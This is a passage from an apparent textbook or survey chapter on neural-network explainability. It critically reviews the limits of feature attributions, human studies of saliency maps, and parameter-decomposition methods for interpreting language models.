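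Knowing more about the model can make attributions informative. Günther and colleagues proved that marginal SHAP values give no reliable information about a decision tree's predictions on other inputs if the tree can be arbitrarily deep, but give some if the user knows a limit on its depth. SHAP values depend only on the average output and on the outputs at points that share at least one feature value with the explained input. A deep enough tree can therefore give different predictions at almost any other points without changing the SHAP values. The negative result holds even for a sum of separate trees, one per feature, where SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly. It also holds for any finite number of explanations.

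An attribution can therefore describe exactly how an output differs from a baseline output and still not support a prediction about other inputs. It can also suggest hypotheses for someone to check, as integrated gradients did for the chemistry network mentioned earlier. Günther and colleagues accept such uses in debugging and data exploration, where an occasional wrong hypothesis does little harm, but they object to relying on attributions alone in legal or safety-critical decisions.

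### Explanations as local approximations

Methods support different predictions partly because they approximate the model in different places. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight common methods all fit a linear function to the model on altered versions of the input. They differ in how they alter the input and in whether the fit matches the model's outputs or its gradients. The table shows five of them.

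| Method | Where the linear function is fitted | What it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | immediately around the input | gradient |
| SmoothGrad | noisy copies of the input | gradient |
| Integrated gradients | the line from zero to the input | gradient |
| LIME | copies with features removed | output |
| Kernel SHAP | the same copies, with other weights | output |

SmoothGrad fits this description because the average of several gradients is the vector with the smallest total squared distance to them. The other three methods are occlusion, gradient times input and a variant of LIME that uses noise. Grad-CAM, DeepLIFT and guided backpropagation don't fit the framework.

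For the two-input network at (1, 0.5), the plain gradient corresponds to the constant function 1, which is exact near the input but wrong by 1 at the baseline. The Shapley values correspond to the function 0.75·x1 + 0.5·x2, which is exact at the input and the baseline but wrong by 0.25 at (1, 0) and (0, 0.5). This second function also wrongly predicts that lowering x1 to 0.9 would lower the output to 0.925.

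Han and colleagues prove a "no free lunch" theorem, under which an explanation that fits well in one neighbourhood must fit badly in some other. The error there is at least as large as the worst-case error of the best linear approximation to the network. For the two-input network with inputs between 0 and 1, that is 0.25. This result mostly restates, in precise terms, that the network isn't linear. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues is stronger because it shows failure in the neighbourhood the user asked about.

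The framework also helps to interpret the removal tests in the previous chapter. Han and colleagues trained a network to predict countries' life expectancy and altered the features that each method ranked as least important. When they set those features to zero, LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added a little noise instead, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did best. This supports the suspicion, raised earlier about RISE, that a test favours methods that resemble it.

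One proposed criterion for choosing between methods is that an explanation of a linear model should return its weights. Gradients and SmoothGrad meet it, while SHAP and integrated gradients return each weight multiplied by the feature's value or by its difference from the baseline. The criterion is sensible for predicting the effect of a change. For example, if a feature has a weight of 2, a value of 1 and a baseline of 3, multiplying the weight by the difference gives an attribution of -4, although raising the feature would raise the output. But the criterion is a poor one for someone who wants to know what each feature added to the score.

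### Equally good models that rank features differently

Two models can make equally good predictions and still have different attributions. In an earlier example, x2 was always equal to x1, and marginal SHAP gave the model f = x1 attributions of (0.5, 0) at (1, 1). The model f = x2 makes the same predictions on all real data, but its attributions are (0, 0.5), and both explanations are correct.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn this observation into a theorem about rankings of overall feature importance, such as the average size of each feature's SHAP values. They define three properties:

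- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's attributions do. (This says nothing about whether the attributions themselves reflect the model.)
- It is stable if it stays the same for every model that training might produce.
- It is complete if it decides the order of every pair of features. This is unrelated to the completeness of SHAP.

The proof depends on the "Rashomon property", which holds when, for any two features in a correlated group, one model gives more importance to the first and another gives more to the second. A complete ranking must put one of the two features first, and a stable ranking must keep the same order for both models, so a ranking that is both complete and stable contradicts one of the models.

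The paper's proof was checked by computer, and the conclusion does follow from the premise. But the conclusion is nearly contained in the premise, and the proof never uses correlation. The result's practical relevance depends on when the premise holds. It holds if two features are interchangeable in the data and the training method has no built-in preference between them, because swapping their roles in one model then gives another that is just as accurate. Features can be correlated without being interchangeable in this way.

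Caraker and colleagues provide evidence of both kinds. They trained 50 models on a breast cancer dataset using XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. Two measurements with a correlation of 0.98, worst perimeter and worst area, had a flip rate of 48%, where 50% would mean that each ranked higher equally often. Some of the instability came from using different data for each run, since holding the data fixed reduced the number of pairs with flip rates above 10% from 162 to 102, out of 435. Neural networks were less stable, with 380 such pairs across 20 networks. Sampling error in Kernel SHAP explains little of this, since repeating Kernel SHAP on a single network produced only 47 such pairs.

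In 32,581 loans from Lending Club, none of the three correlated pairs was unstable. One pair, the borrower's age and the length of their credit history, had a correlation of 0.86, but age was about three times as important. The paper's subtitle, that no ranking can have all three properties "under collinearity", is therefore too broad, because the features must also be about equally important.

Caraker and colleagues found at least one unstable pair of correlated features in 68% of 77 public datasets. The problem is common, but a dataset with hundreds of features counts as unstable even if only one unimportant pair changes order.

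The proposed remedy is to train about 25 models, average their importance scores and report ties when the order is uncertain. This could matter to the lenders in the first chapter, who must give refused applicants the principal reasons. In a simulation with five correlated kinds of income, 43% of refused applicants would have received different main reasons depending on which of 25 models the lender used. Averaging gave every applicant a stable main reason. But in the example with the exact copy, averaging the two models' attributions gives (0.25, 0.25), which credits a feature that the lender's own model may ignore. A lender that must report what its model did still needs that model's attribution, even if retraining would change it.

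## Whether explanations help people

An attribution can describe a model correctly and still mislead its reader, as SHAP's value of 0.75 for x1 could. How often this happens depends partly on the reader, so researchers have also run experiments in which people use attributions to judge a model or predict its output.

### Studies in the Grad-CAM and SHAP papers

Selvaraju and colleagues ran two studies with paid online workers. In one, they chose photographs containing exactly two kinds of object and made a separate map for each kind. They asked 43 workers which of the two objects each map depicted. The workers were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM, 53.33% with DeconvNet and 44.44% with guided backpropagation. Guessing would be right half the time, so even the best result was modest. Workers shown a hand-drawn outline of the right object would have been right close to 100% of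 the time, so the study tests whether a map singles out one class, but not whether the network used the highlighted pixels.

In the other study, 54 workers compared maps from AlexNet and the more accurate VGG-16 on images that both networks had classified correctly. They rated the networks' relative reliability from -2 to 2, where 2 meant that VGG-16 was clearly more reliable. The average was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation. Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that the maps help people trust the better network. But guided backpropagation partly reproduces the image whatever the network has learned, and does so better with small filters. VGG-16's filters are 3 pixels wide, while those in AlexNet's first layer are 11, so the workers may just have preferred the sharper pictures.

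Lundberg and Lee told people short stories about simple rules and asked them to divide the credit. In one story, a sickness score is 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. For a patient with both, SHAP gives each symptom a credit of 1. In the other story, three men win $1 for each question that the best scorer among them answers correctly. They answer 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, so they win $5, which SHAP divides into $3, $2 and nothing. The most common answers, among 30 people for the first story and 52 for the second, agreed much more closely with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT.

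Lundberg and Lee report only the most common answer to each story, which could have come from a minority. They also assume that a good explanation matches the one given by a person who understands the model. Everyone in the study knew the whole rule, so the results show that SHAP divides credit much as people do, but not that SHAP values help anyone understand an unfamiliar model. Someone who saw only the +1 for fever would expect the sickness score to fall without the fever, but it would rise from 2 to 5.

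### Finding a model's bias

Selvaraju and colleagues also used Grad-CAM to find a fault in a classifier they had trained. The classifier, a VGG-16 network, learned to distinguish doctors from nurses using the top 250 results for each from an image search engine. It did well on other images from the search engine but was only 82% accurate in a later test. The maps showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles, and it misclassified several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The researchers added male nurses and female doctors while keeping the number of images the same, and the retrained network reached 90% accuracy on a more balanced test set.

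Here the researchers used the maps to form a hypothesis, then checked it by counting images and retraining the network. But this is a single case, and many people would have suspected a gender bias without the maps. The misclassified photographs alone might also have revealed it.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help users detect a spurious cue they don't already suspect. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background as the cue in one class of the training images. They counted a network as faulty if adding the cue to other images switched its prediction to that class more than 85% of the time.

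If an X-ray contained the tag, the maps of a faulty network usually highlighted it. They were much less reliable at revealing the blurred background. The maps of normal networks often highlighted the tag too, although those networks ignored it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal the fault in images without the tag. On hand X-rays, the maps of normal and faulty networks did look fairly different for every method except guided backpropagation, with a structural similarity of 0.35 to 0.39, but someone with only one network has nothing to compare its maps with. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another measure for the same situation and reaches a more optimistic conclusion about whether some methods can expose unknown cues.

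Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some participants had received a warning about possible spurious cues. The table shows median ratings from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user names, such as stripes.

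| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

SmoothGrad made people slightly warier of the faulty model, but their rating of 3 was not a rejection. Only people who had both TCAV and a warning rejected the model.

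### Predicting what a model will do

Testing whether people can predict a classifier's output measures understanding more directly than a recommendation does. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) ran this test with 1,150 online participants in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images and the classifier's predictions for them, with or without maps, and then predicted its output for seven new images. The new images were shown without maps, since a map could give away the answer. A control group studied maps from a method that ignores the classifier, in case any picture at all made people pay more attention.

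Each of the three tasks used a different classifier. The first distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. The second sorted leaves into two plant families that are hard for non-experts to tell apart. The third often confused kit foxes with red foxes. In the husky and fox tasks, half of the classifier's predictions were wrong, so participants couldn't succeed by naming the animal themselves. The table shows accuracy in the last round.

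| Maps studied | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
| Maps that ignore the classifier | 61.4% | 80.2% | 48.5% |
| Plain gradient | 73.3% | 82.4% | 58.2% |
| Integrated gradients | 73.2% | 85.3% | 58.3% |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 86.3% | 61.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |

Over all three rounds, Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and occlusion helped significantly with the huskies and wolves. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients helped with the leaves, and no method helped with the foxes.

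The husky result is the best evidence that maps can teach people something true about a model, including a bias nobody has pointed out to them. It is compatible with the results of Adebayo and colleagues because every photograph has a background, so the maps could show the cue each time. A hospital tag, however, appears in a map only if the user happens to choose an image that contains one.

Colin and colleagues also scored each method with the deletion test. Methods with better scores didn't help people more, and if anything they helped slightly less. This may reflect the flaws of the deletion test described earlier as much as the relationship between faithfulness and usefulness.

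Their explanation for the fox result is that a map shows where the evidence is but not what it is. Highlighting a fox's ears doesn't show whether their shape, size or colour mattered. In support, they found that maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. With only three tasks, though, other differences between the tasks could explain the pattern.

### Spotting a model's mistakes

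Many people want an explanation to help them decide whether to believe a prediction. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations help with this, using 950 participants, 50 for each combination of method and task. In one task, participants saw a photograph of a bird and a Grad-CAM map for the predicted species, but not the species' name, and judged whether the prediction was right. They believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones.

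Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias and conclude that explanations lead people to trust even wrong predictions. However, no participants judged the same predictions without a map, so the study can't show that the maps caused the trust. It does show that the maps did little to help participants tell correct predictions from incorrect ones.

In a second task, participants saw four maps of the same photograph, each for a different species, and had to pick the correct one. They succeeded 71.2% of the time when the classifier was right and 26.4% of the time when it was wrong, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The maps may still have been faithful, because a faithful map shows what the classifier relied on, and a wrong prediction can rest on evidence that looks sensible.

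Participants still valued the explanations. On average, they would have switched to a model without them only if it was 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses, or 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones.

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) included a group without heatmaps. All 320 participants saw a photograph, a predicted label and the classifier's confidence, and judged whether the label was right. Some also saw a heatmap, and others saw the three most similar training images from the predicted class. One heatmap method used a separate network that finds the most eye-catching object and ignores the classifier. Another heatmap method, Extremal Perturbation, searches for the region that best preserves the classifier's confidence.

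| Shown in addition to the confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.85% | 56.67% |
| Heatmap that ignores the classifier | 72.06% | 61.67% |
| Three similar training images | 76.08% | 57.20% |

The classifier got two thirds of these images wrong, half of those because of deliberate adversarial changes. Nguyen and colleagues also estimated accuracy for ordinary ImageNet photographs, weighting easy and hard cases by how often they occur. On these, heatmaps raised accuracy from 84.79% with the classifier's confidence alone to as much as 88.77%. But the heatmap that ignores the classifier also helped, so part of the benefit may come from drawing attention to the main object rather than from explaining the classifier.

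The results went in the same direction for experts. Five machine learning researchers with Grad-CAM averaged 68.00%, and six with similar training images averaged 76.67%, but these groups are too small to support a firm conclusion.

### Maps that look right

In medicine, a saliency map can be checked against what a doctor would highlight. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven methods with radiologists on ten findings, such as fluid around the lungs. Two radiologists outlined each finding as the reference, and three others outlined them independently to show how closely experts agree.

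The best combination was Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121. Its maps overlapped the reference outlines about a quarter less than the second group of radiologists' outlines did, and their brightest point fell inside the reference 29.4% less often than the point a radiologist chose. The maps did worst on small, scattered or irregularly shaped findings. But on two findings, they overlapped the reference more than the radiologists' outlines did.

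The network detected support devices such as tubes very well, with a 96.9% chance of ranking an X-ray that showed one above an X-ray that didn't, but the brightest point of the map was on the device only 35.7% of the time. Either the map was wrong or the network used something else in the X-rays, and Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison can't distinguish the two. No doctor used the maps to make a diagnosis either, so the study measures the maps' plausibility rather than their faithfulness or usefulness. *MedicalPatchNet*, a 2026 study of a classifier designed to explain itself, uses the same reference outlines to compare the classifier's maps with Grad-CAM's.

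*Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) describes treating human annotations as the correct answer as an error. *AttributionLab* (2023) explains that if a map highlights the object a person expects, the person concludes that the network used it and that the method works, when the network may have used something else. Some users may not be looking for such errors. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, cites a survey in which clinicians saw explanations as a way to justify their decisions, a purpose that a plausible map serves whether or not it is faithful.

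The same problem affects models that build the explanation into the decision, for example by matching a bird's wing to a typical wing from the training images. In the *HIVE* study, participants believed 53.6% of the wrong predictions made by ProtoPNet, one such model. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) examined transformer versions of these models, in which attention mixes information from the whole image. When they painted over a part with a uniform colour, the models still assigned it 75% to 95% of its original evidence. A reader of the explanation would think the wing had decided the prediction, when most of the evidence had come from elsewhere.

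Tomczyk and colleagues built a classifier that processes each part of the input separately. Its explanations predicted the effect of removing a part with a rank correlation of 0.94, compared with at most 0.34 for the other explanations. This correlation measures faithfulness, not whether reading the explanations helps people judge the model.

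## Explanations that start from the weights

A heatmap can show that a classifier relied on background snow when it mislabeled a husky as a wolf, but not which weights linked the snow to that label. Someone who wants to repair the network needs to find those weights. A smaller group of methods therefore starts by identifying the parameters that perform a particular function, then finds which inputs use them.

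### The filters behind one mistake

Levin, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Where do Models go Wrong?*, make saliency maps of parameters instead of pixels. They take an image that the network misclassifies and compute the loss for the correct label, then its gradient with respect to the parameters, as in training. A filter's raw score is the average size of the gradient over its weights.

Filters near the input get high raw scores on almost every image, so Levin and colleagues standardise the scores. They subtract the filter's average score over the ImageNet validation images and divide by its standard deviation. If a filter averages 10 with a standard deviation of 4, a raw score of 12 becomes 0.5. If another averages 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, a raw score of 3.5 becomes 3. Standardising also cancels the effect of rescaling a filter's own weights, which changes its raw score by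 the same factor on every image. (It doesn't fully protect filters in the next layer, whose weights must change to compensate.)

They tested the scores on a ResNet-50. Removing the 30 or so highest-scoring filters corrected 12% of the misclassified images, and removing more filters corrected fewer images. Removing the top 100 lowered the network's confidence in the wrong class by up to 30%, compared with about 7% for 100 random filters.

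They also fine-tuned the network on single misclassified images. One gradient step limited to the top 150 filters (about 0.6% of the total) corrected the image as often as a step on the whole network. This is partly to be expected, because a step lowers the loss most where the gradient is large. Better evidence is that the step also corrected images from a separate test set with similar filter scores, and did so more often than a step on random filters. Images with similar scores often involved the same confusion. One group consisted of beagles classified as basset hounds, or the reverse, in photographs that hid the dogs' legs or were taken from above.

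To link the chosen filters to parts of the image, Levin and colleagues multiply the filters' scores by 100 and compute how strongly each pixel affects the distance between the real scores and the inflated ones. For a photo of a great white shark that the network classified as a killer whale, the map highlighted a seal and a boat. Covering the seal alone did not correct the answer, but covering all the most highlighted areas did. Pasting those areas into 40 other shark photos raised the probability of "killer whale" in 39 of them.

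The method needs the correct label, so it can only explain known mistakes. A large gradient shows where a small change would help, which may not be where the error arose. The method also treats filters as the basic units of the network, although one filter can have several unrelated functions.

### Splitting the weights into components

Parameter decomposition is an attempt to divide a network into better parts than filters or units. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The weights involved may belong to many units in several layers, but together they form one vector in parameter space. Removing that vector should change the output when the network uses the fact, and not otherwise.

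Such a vector is called a parameter component. It has an entry for every weight in the network, though most entries may be zero. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, make four demands on a set of components:

- They add up to the network's original weights.
- Each input needs only a few of them.
- For that input, one can remove the others in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the output.
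- Each component is as simple as possible.

In the two-input network, for example, one can split the hidden weights (-1, -1) into (-1, 0) and (0, -1), leaving the biases and the output weight unchanged. The table shows which of the two components the network needs to produce its usual output.

| Input | Output | Components needed |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | neither |
| (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | (0, -1) |
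| (0.3, 0.2) | 0.5 | both |
| (1, 0.5) | 1 | (-1, 0) |
| (1, 1) | 1 | either one |

At (1, 0.5), removing the component (0, -1) raises the sum inside the hidden unit from -0.5 to 0, so the unit stays off and the output is still 1. Removing (-1, 0) lowers the output to 0.5. At (1, 1), removing either component alone leaves the output unchanged, but removing both changes it, so the choice of which one to remove is arbitrary.

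The third demand rules out invented components. For example, (5, 0) and (-5, 0) could be added to the list because they sum to zero, and removing both never changes the output. But removing only (5, 0) at (0.3, 0.2) changes the output from 0.5 to 1, so neither counts as unneeded there.

### From attributions to random removal

Braun and colleagues introduced the first method of this kind, an attribution-based one, in January 2025. It starts with a set of trainable components and uses the parameter gradient to estimate how much each one matters for a given input. It then runs the network with only the highest-scoring components and trains them to reproduce the original output. Other terms in the loss make the components add up to the original weights and keep each one simple. The method recovered the known parts of three toy networks, including one that computed more functions than it had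 hidden units and another that spread each function over several layers.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) lists three faults in that method. Every component takes up as much memory as the whole network. The user must choose in advance how many components an input needs on average, and a poor choice ruins the result. Gradient attributions are also unreliable, for the same reasons as in saliency maps. For example, at the input (1, 0.5), the two-input network's hidden unit is off, so the gradient gives both components a score of zero, although the network needs one of them.

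Their stochastic method replaces full components with rank-one subcomponents. Each subcomponent belongs to a single weight matrix and consists of a "read" vector and a "write" vector. It adds the write vector to the output, scaled by how much of the incoming activation lies along the read vector. A 768 by 3,072 matrix has about 2.4 million entries, but a rank-one subcomponent of it needs only 3,840 numbers. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition. Subcomponents that work together can later be grouped into full components.

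In place of gradients, the method trains a second function to predict each subcomponent's causal importance g for the current input, from 0 (removable) to 1 (needed). During training, it multiplies the subcomponent by

m = g + (1 - g)·r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 therefore stays in full, while one with g = 0 is scaled by a random amount. The output must stay close to the original, and a penalty pushes every g towards zero.

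Suppose g is wrongly 0 for both components of the two-input network at (1, 0.5). With random multipliers of 0.4 and 0.2, the sum inside the hidden unit is 1 - 0.4 - 0.1 = 0.5, so the output falls from 1 to 0.5 and training corrects the predicted values of g. If g is 1 for (-1, 0) and 0 for (0, -1), the output stays at 1 whatever the random multipliers are.

The importance function links subcomponents back to inputs. After training, researchers can run it on a large collection of text and list the passages where the model depends on a given subcomponent.

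The stochastic method worked on the earlier toy networks and on harder ones where the attribution-based method struggled. Christensen and Smith (2025) adapted it to transformers in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* by letting the importance function use the other tokens in a text. They decomposed GPT-2 Small using just two sentences, about the sports that Kobe Bryant and Tiger Woods play. Suppressing one or two rank-one directions made the model much less likely to output the right sport, but it could still output Tiger Woods when prompted for the most famous athlete in golf.

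### Adversarial removal

The 2026 paper by Bushnaq and colleagues introduced adversarial parameter decomposition. This method keeps the random removals but also searches for the most damaging ones, using gradient steps to find the multipliers that change the output most.

Random removal can miss serious problems because small errors cancel. Suppose 100 subcomponents are judged unnecessary for an input, but half of them raise a logit by 0.01 and half lower it by 0.01. With random multipliers, their total effect is typically about 0.03. An adversary that keeps only the subcomponents that raise the logit increases it by 0.5.

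The other change is a penalty on subcomponents that many inputs need. A rank-one piece can still combine unrelated jobs, as the hidden weights (-1, -1) do in the two-input network. If four inputs have only x1 above zero and four have only x2, the unsplit weights are needed eight times. After splitting, each half is needed four times, so the total is still eight and requiring few components favours neither version. The new penalty multiplies each count by log2(1 + count), which gives 25.4 for the unsplit weights and 18.6 for the two halves together, so it favours splitting them.

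| Method | Parts | What decides which parts an input needs | How training removes the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution-based | full parameter vectors | parameter gradients | all at once |
| Stochastic | rank-one | a learned function | by random amounts |
| Adversarial | rank-one, with a penalty on frequent use | a larger learned function | by random and worst-case amounts |

### A language model in 9,972 pieces

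Bushnaq and colleagues applied the adversarial method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They decomposed its 24 attention and feed-forward matrices, which contain about 28 million of those parameters, and left out the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. They allowed for 38,912 subcomponents, and the decomposition used 9,972 of them. The model needed an average of 205 subcomponents at each position in a text.

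The table shows how well the model predicts text when it runs on these pieces. The last column shows what fraction of its original training the model had completed when it had the same loss.

| Subcomponents used | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unneeded ones reduced by random amounts | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Unneeded ones removed | 2.94 | 11.8% |
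| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

When the loss rises from 2.71 to 2.94, the typical probability of the correct next token falls from about 6.7% to 5.3%. That is a modest drop for discarding about 98% of the 9,972 pieces at each position. The share of training falls much more sharply because the original model made most of its progress early in training.

The decomposition meets the third demand only loosely. After 20 steps of adversarial search, the outputs differed from the original by a KL divergence of 0.83, where 0 means identical probabilities. After 160 steps the divergence was 25.3, so removing some combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents changes the output drastically. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete robustness, because an adversary can exploit faint noise from parts that hardly matter, but they admit they don't know how much is enough.

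Many subcomponents have recognisable roles. One in the second layer responds to "and", "or" and "but", and another to opening angle brackets. One pair works across several attention heads to make the model attend to recent tokens. Removing the pair's contribution eliminated this attention in all the heads that showed it. This shared role would be hard to discover by studying heads individually.

In the sentence "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Bushnaq and colleagues first looked for the fewest subcomponents that could reproduce this prediction with everything else removed. They found six, which form two pathways. One carries forward the information that "princess" is female, and the other makes a pronoun more likely after the verb. These six alone give "her" a probability of 0.895, but when an adversary can partly restore the removed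 subcomponents, the probability falls below 0.0005.

Repeating the search with an adversary produced 150 subcomponents, which kept the probability at 0.443 under attack. The six-part explanation is easy to understand and reproduces the answer, but it leaves out most of the computation, including whatever suppresses other possible words. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that much of the research that isolates small circuits without adversarial tests has the same problem.

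### Comparison with transcoders

The main alternative decomposes activations instead of weights. A transcoder is a substitute for a feed-forward block, trained to produce the same output through a much wider hidden layer in which only a few units are active at a time. These units are often easier to interpret than the original ones. A cross-layer transcoder also lets each unit contribute to several later layers. Bushnaq and colleagues object that a transcoder is a different network, which may reach the same output in another way.

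They replaced all four feed-forward blocks of their model with either transcoders or subcomponents. With the same number of active parts, the subcomponents increased the loss less than the transcoders did, under every counting method they used. But they had trained the subcomponents to preserve the model's final output and the transcoders to preserve the output of each layer. When both were trained on the same objective, the subcomponents no longer had a clear lead, although they did better on tests that differed from their training.

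In the interpretability comparison, a language model received several texts that activated the same part and one that didn't, and had to find the one that didn't. Subcomponents did about as well as ordinary transcoders, provided that importances below 0.1 were ignored.

The clearest difference was in feature splitting, where a larger transcoder replaces one broad unit with several narrow ones. The number of units in use grew almost in proportion to the transcoder's size, but the adversarial method used between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents whether it had half or four times the usual number available. The third demand explains this stability, because an unneeded fragment of a broad mechanism would disrupt the output whenever an adversary restored it.

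### Editing by hand

If a subcomponent does only one job, changing it should change only that job. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on a subcomponent that responds to the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in a smiley. They replaced its write vector with one that favours the letter "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces.

The edit worked, with some side effects. Bushnaq and colleagues also trained LoRA adapters, small matrices added to the original weights, to make the same change. Adapters trained on 10 examples disturbed the surrounding text less than the manual edit did, but disturbed other text more. Adapters trained on 947 examples disturbed both less than the manual edit. The researchers call their example "cherry picked", because the model had an unusually clear set of subcomponents for emoticons. The edit shows that changing a subcomponent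 can change the model's behavior in a chosen way, but ordinary fine-tuning still works better when there is enough data.

### Decomposing one task

A full decomposition takes a lot of compute. The published dimensions of the adversarial method imply that its network for predicting importance has about 540 million parameters, 19 times the number of weights it helps to explain. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, July 2026) presents a version that takes less compute and decomposes only what the network needs to process a chosen set of inputs.

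The method trains on both target inputs and general text. On the target inputs, a few subcomponents must reproduce the output. On general text, the method also keeps a catch-all component, which contains everything in the weights that the subcomponents leave out. Without the general text, the subcomponents could take any form in directions that the target inputs never use, and removing them would have unpredictable effects on other inputs.

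They first extracted the parts that the four-layer model needs for CSS, the language that styles web pages. This took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition and produced 1,638 subcomponents. A model made only of these subcomponents behaved much like the original on CSS but failed on English and other programming languages.

A harder test used a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters outside its token matrices. Python programmers usually abbreviate the libraries numpy and pandas to "np" and "pd", and the model had memorised both abbreviations. Vigouroux and Sharkey found subcomponents specific to each library and swapped the write vectors of two pairs, rescaling them to match. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", while its predictions on most other text hardly changed. This result is stronger evidence than good reconstruction,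 because they had not trained the decomposition to support these swaps. However, they tried only two pairs, and short memorised phrases are an easy case.

The targeted method may also miss duplicate mechanisms. If two mechanisms can each produce the right answer, as at (1, 1) in the two-input network, the training objective rewards keeping one and leaving the other in the catch-all component. Vigouroux and Sharkey found preliminary signs of this in the CSS decomposition. Someone trying to delete a fact from a model could therefore remove one copy and leave another.

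### Tying weights to activations

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, September 2026) combines the two approaches. Its method jointly learns a sparse set of activation features and a set of rank-one weight components. Each component is paired with one feature and is active only when that feature is. The components must reproduce the output of their own weight matrix, so the training signal doesn't have to be backpropagated from the network's output.

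The test covered one matrix in each of three models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. The table shows how often a language model found the intruder, compared with 0.20 by chance.

| Method | GPT-2 Small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues' method | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Adversarial decomposition | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

Adversarial decomposition scored close to chance on the two larger models, even when Cao and colleagues ignored low importances. They also removed the components that most affected a chosen activation feature. On Qwen-3-8B, removing the components found by their method concentrated the change on that feature 6.7 times as well as removing random components did, compared with 0.9 times for adversarial decomposition. They attribute the adversarial method's poor results to the long distance between the matrix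 and the final output. That can't be the whole explanation, because adding their local training signal to the adversarial method raised its intruder scores only to 0.25 and 0.24.

However, Cao and colleagues drop two of the four demands. Their components need not add up to the original weights, and training doesn't test removing components in arbitrary combinations. They found that these requirements had mixed or negative effects on their measures, but those measures test whether components are coherent and easy to edit, not whether they match the network's own computation. They describe a transcoder as a special case of their formulation, so the objection that a transcoder may imitate the network through a different computation also applies to their method.

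They decomposed all 72 matrices in GPT-2 Small and looked for a circuit, found by earlier researchers, that identifies who receives something in a sentence with two names. The decomposition recovered components for several of the circuit's known steps. Removing one pair from the weights largely suppressed the attention pattern that the circuit depends on.

### How far this reaches

An online announcement of the adversarial method, also titled *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, calls the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". The near-chance scores on larger models suggest it isn't ready, although those scores come from the developers of a rival method. None of these studies has decomposed a whole model with billions of parameters, and the largest commercial models are far bigger.

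Repeated runs also give different pieces. Vigouroux and Sharkey cite two full decompositions of the four-layer model in which the closest matching vectors had average similarities of about 0.5, where 1 would mean the same direction. Some of this variation is harmless, because a mechanism that needs several rank-one pieces can be divided in more than one way. But the variation makes the role of a single piece less certain.

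Even a stable piece has no label, so researchers name it by reading the passages where the model depends on it. The explanation therefore again relies on a person, or another language model, recognising what the passages have in common. Automatic labels for the four-layer model missed that two subcomponents respond mainly to the start of a text. One subcomponent on the "princess" pathway responds to scientific writing as well as female names, so an explanation based only on gender is incomplete. Bushnaq and colleagues also trace how subcomponents influence one another using gradients, which can underestimate an influence in flat regions, as input gradients do.

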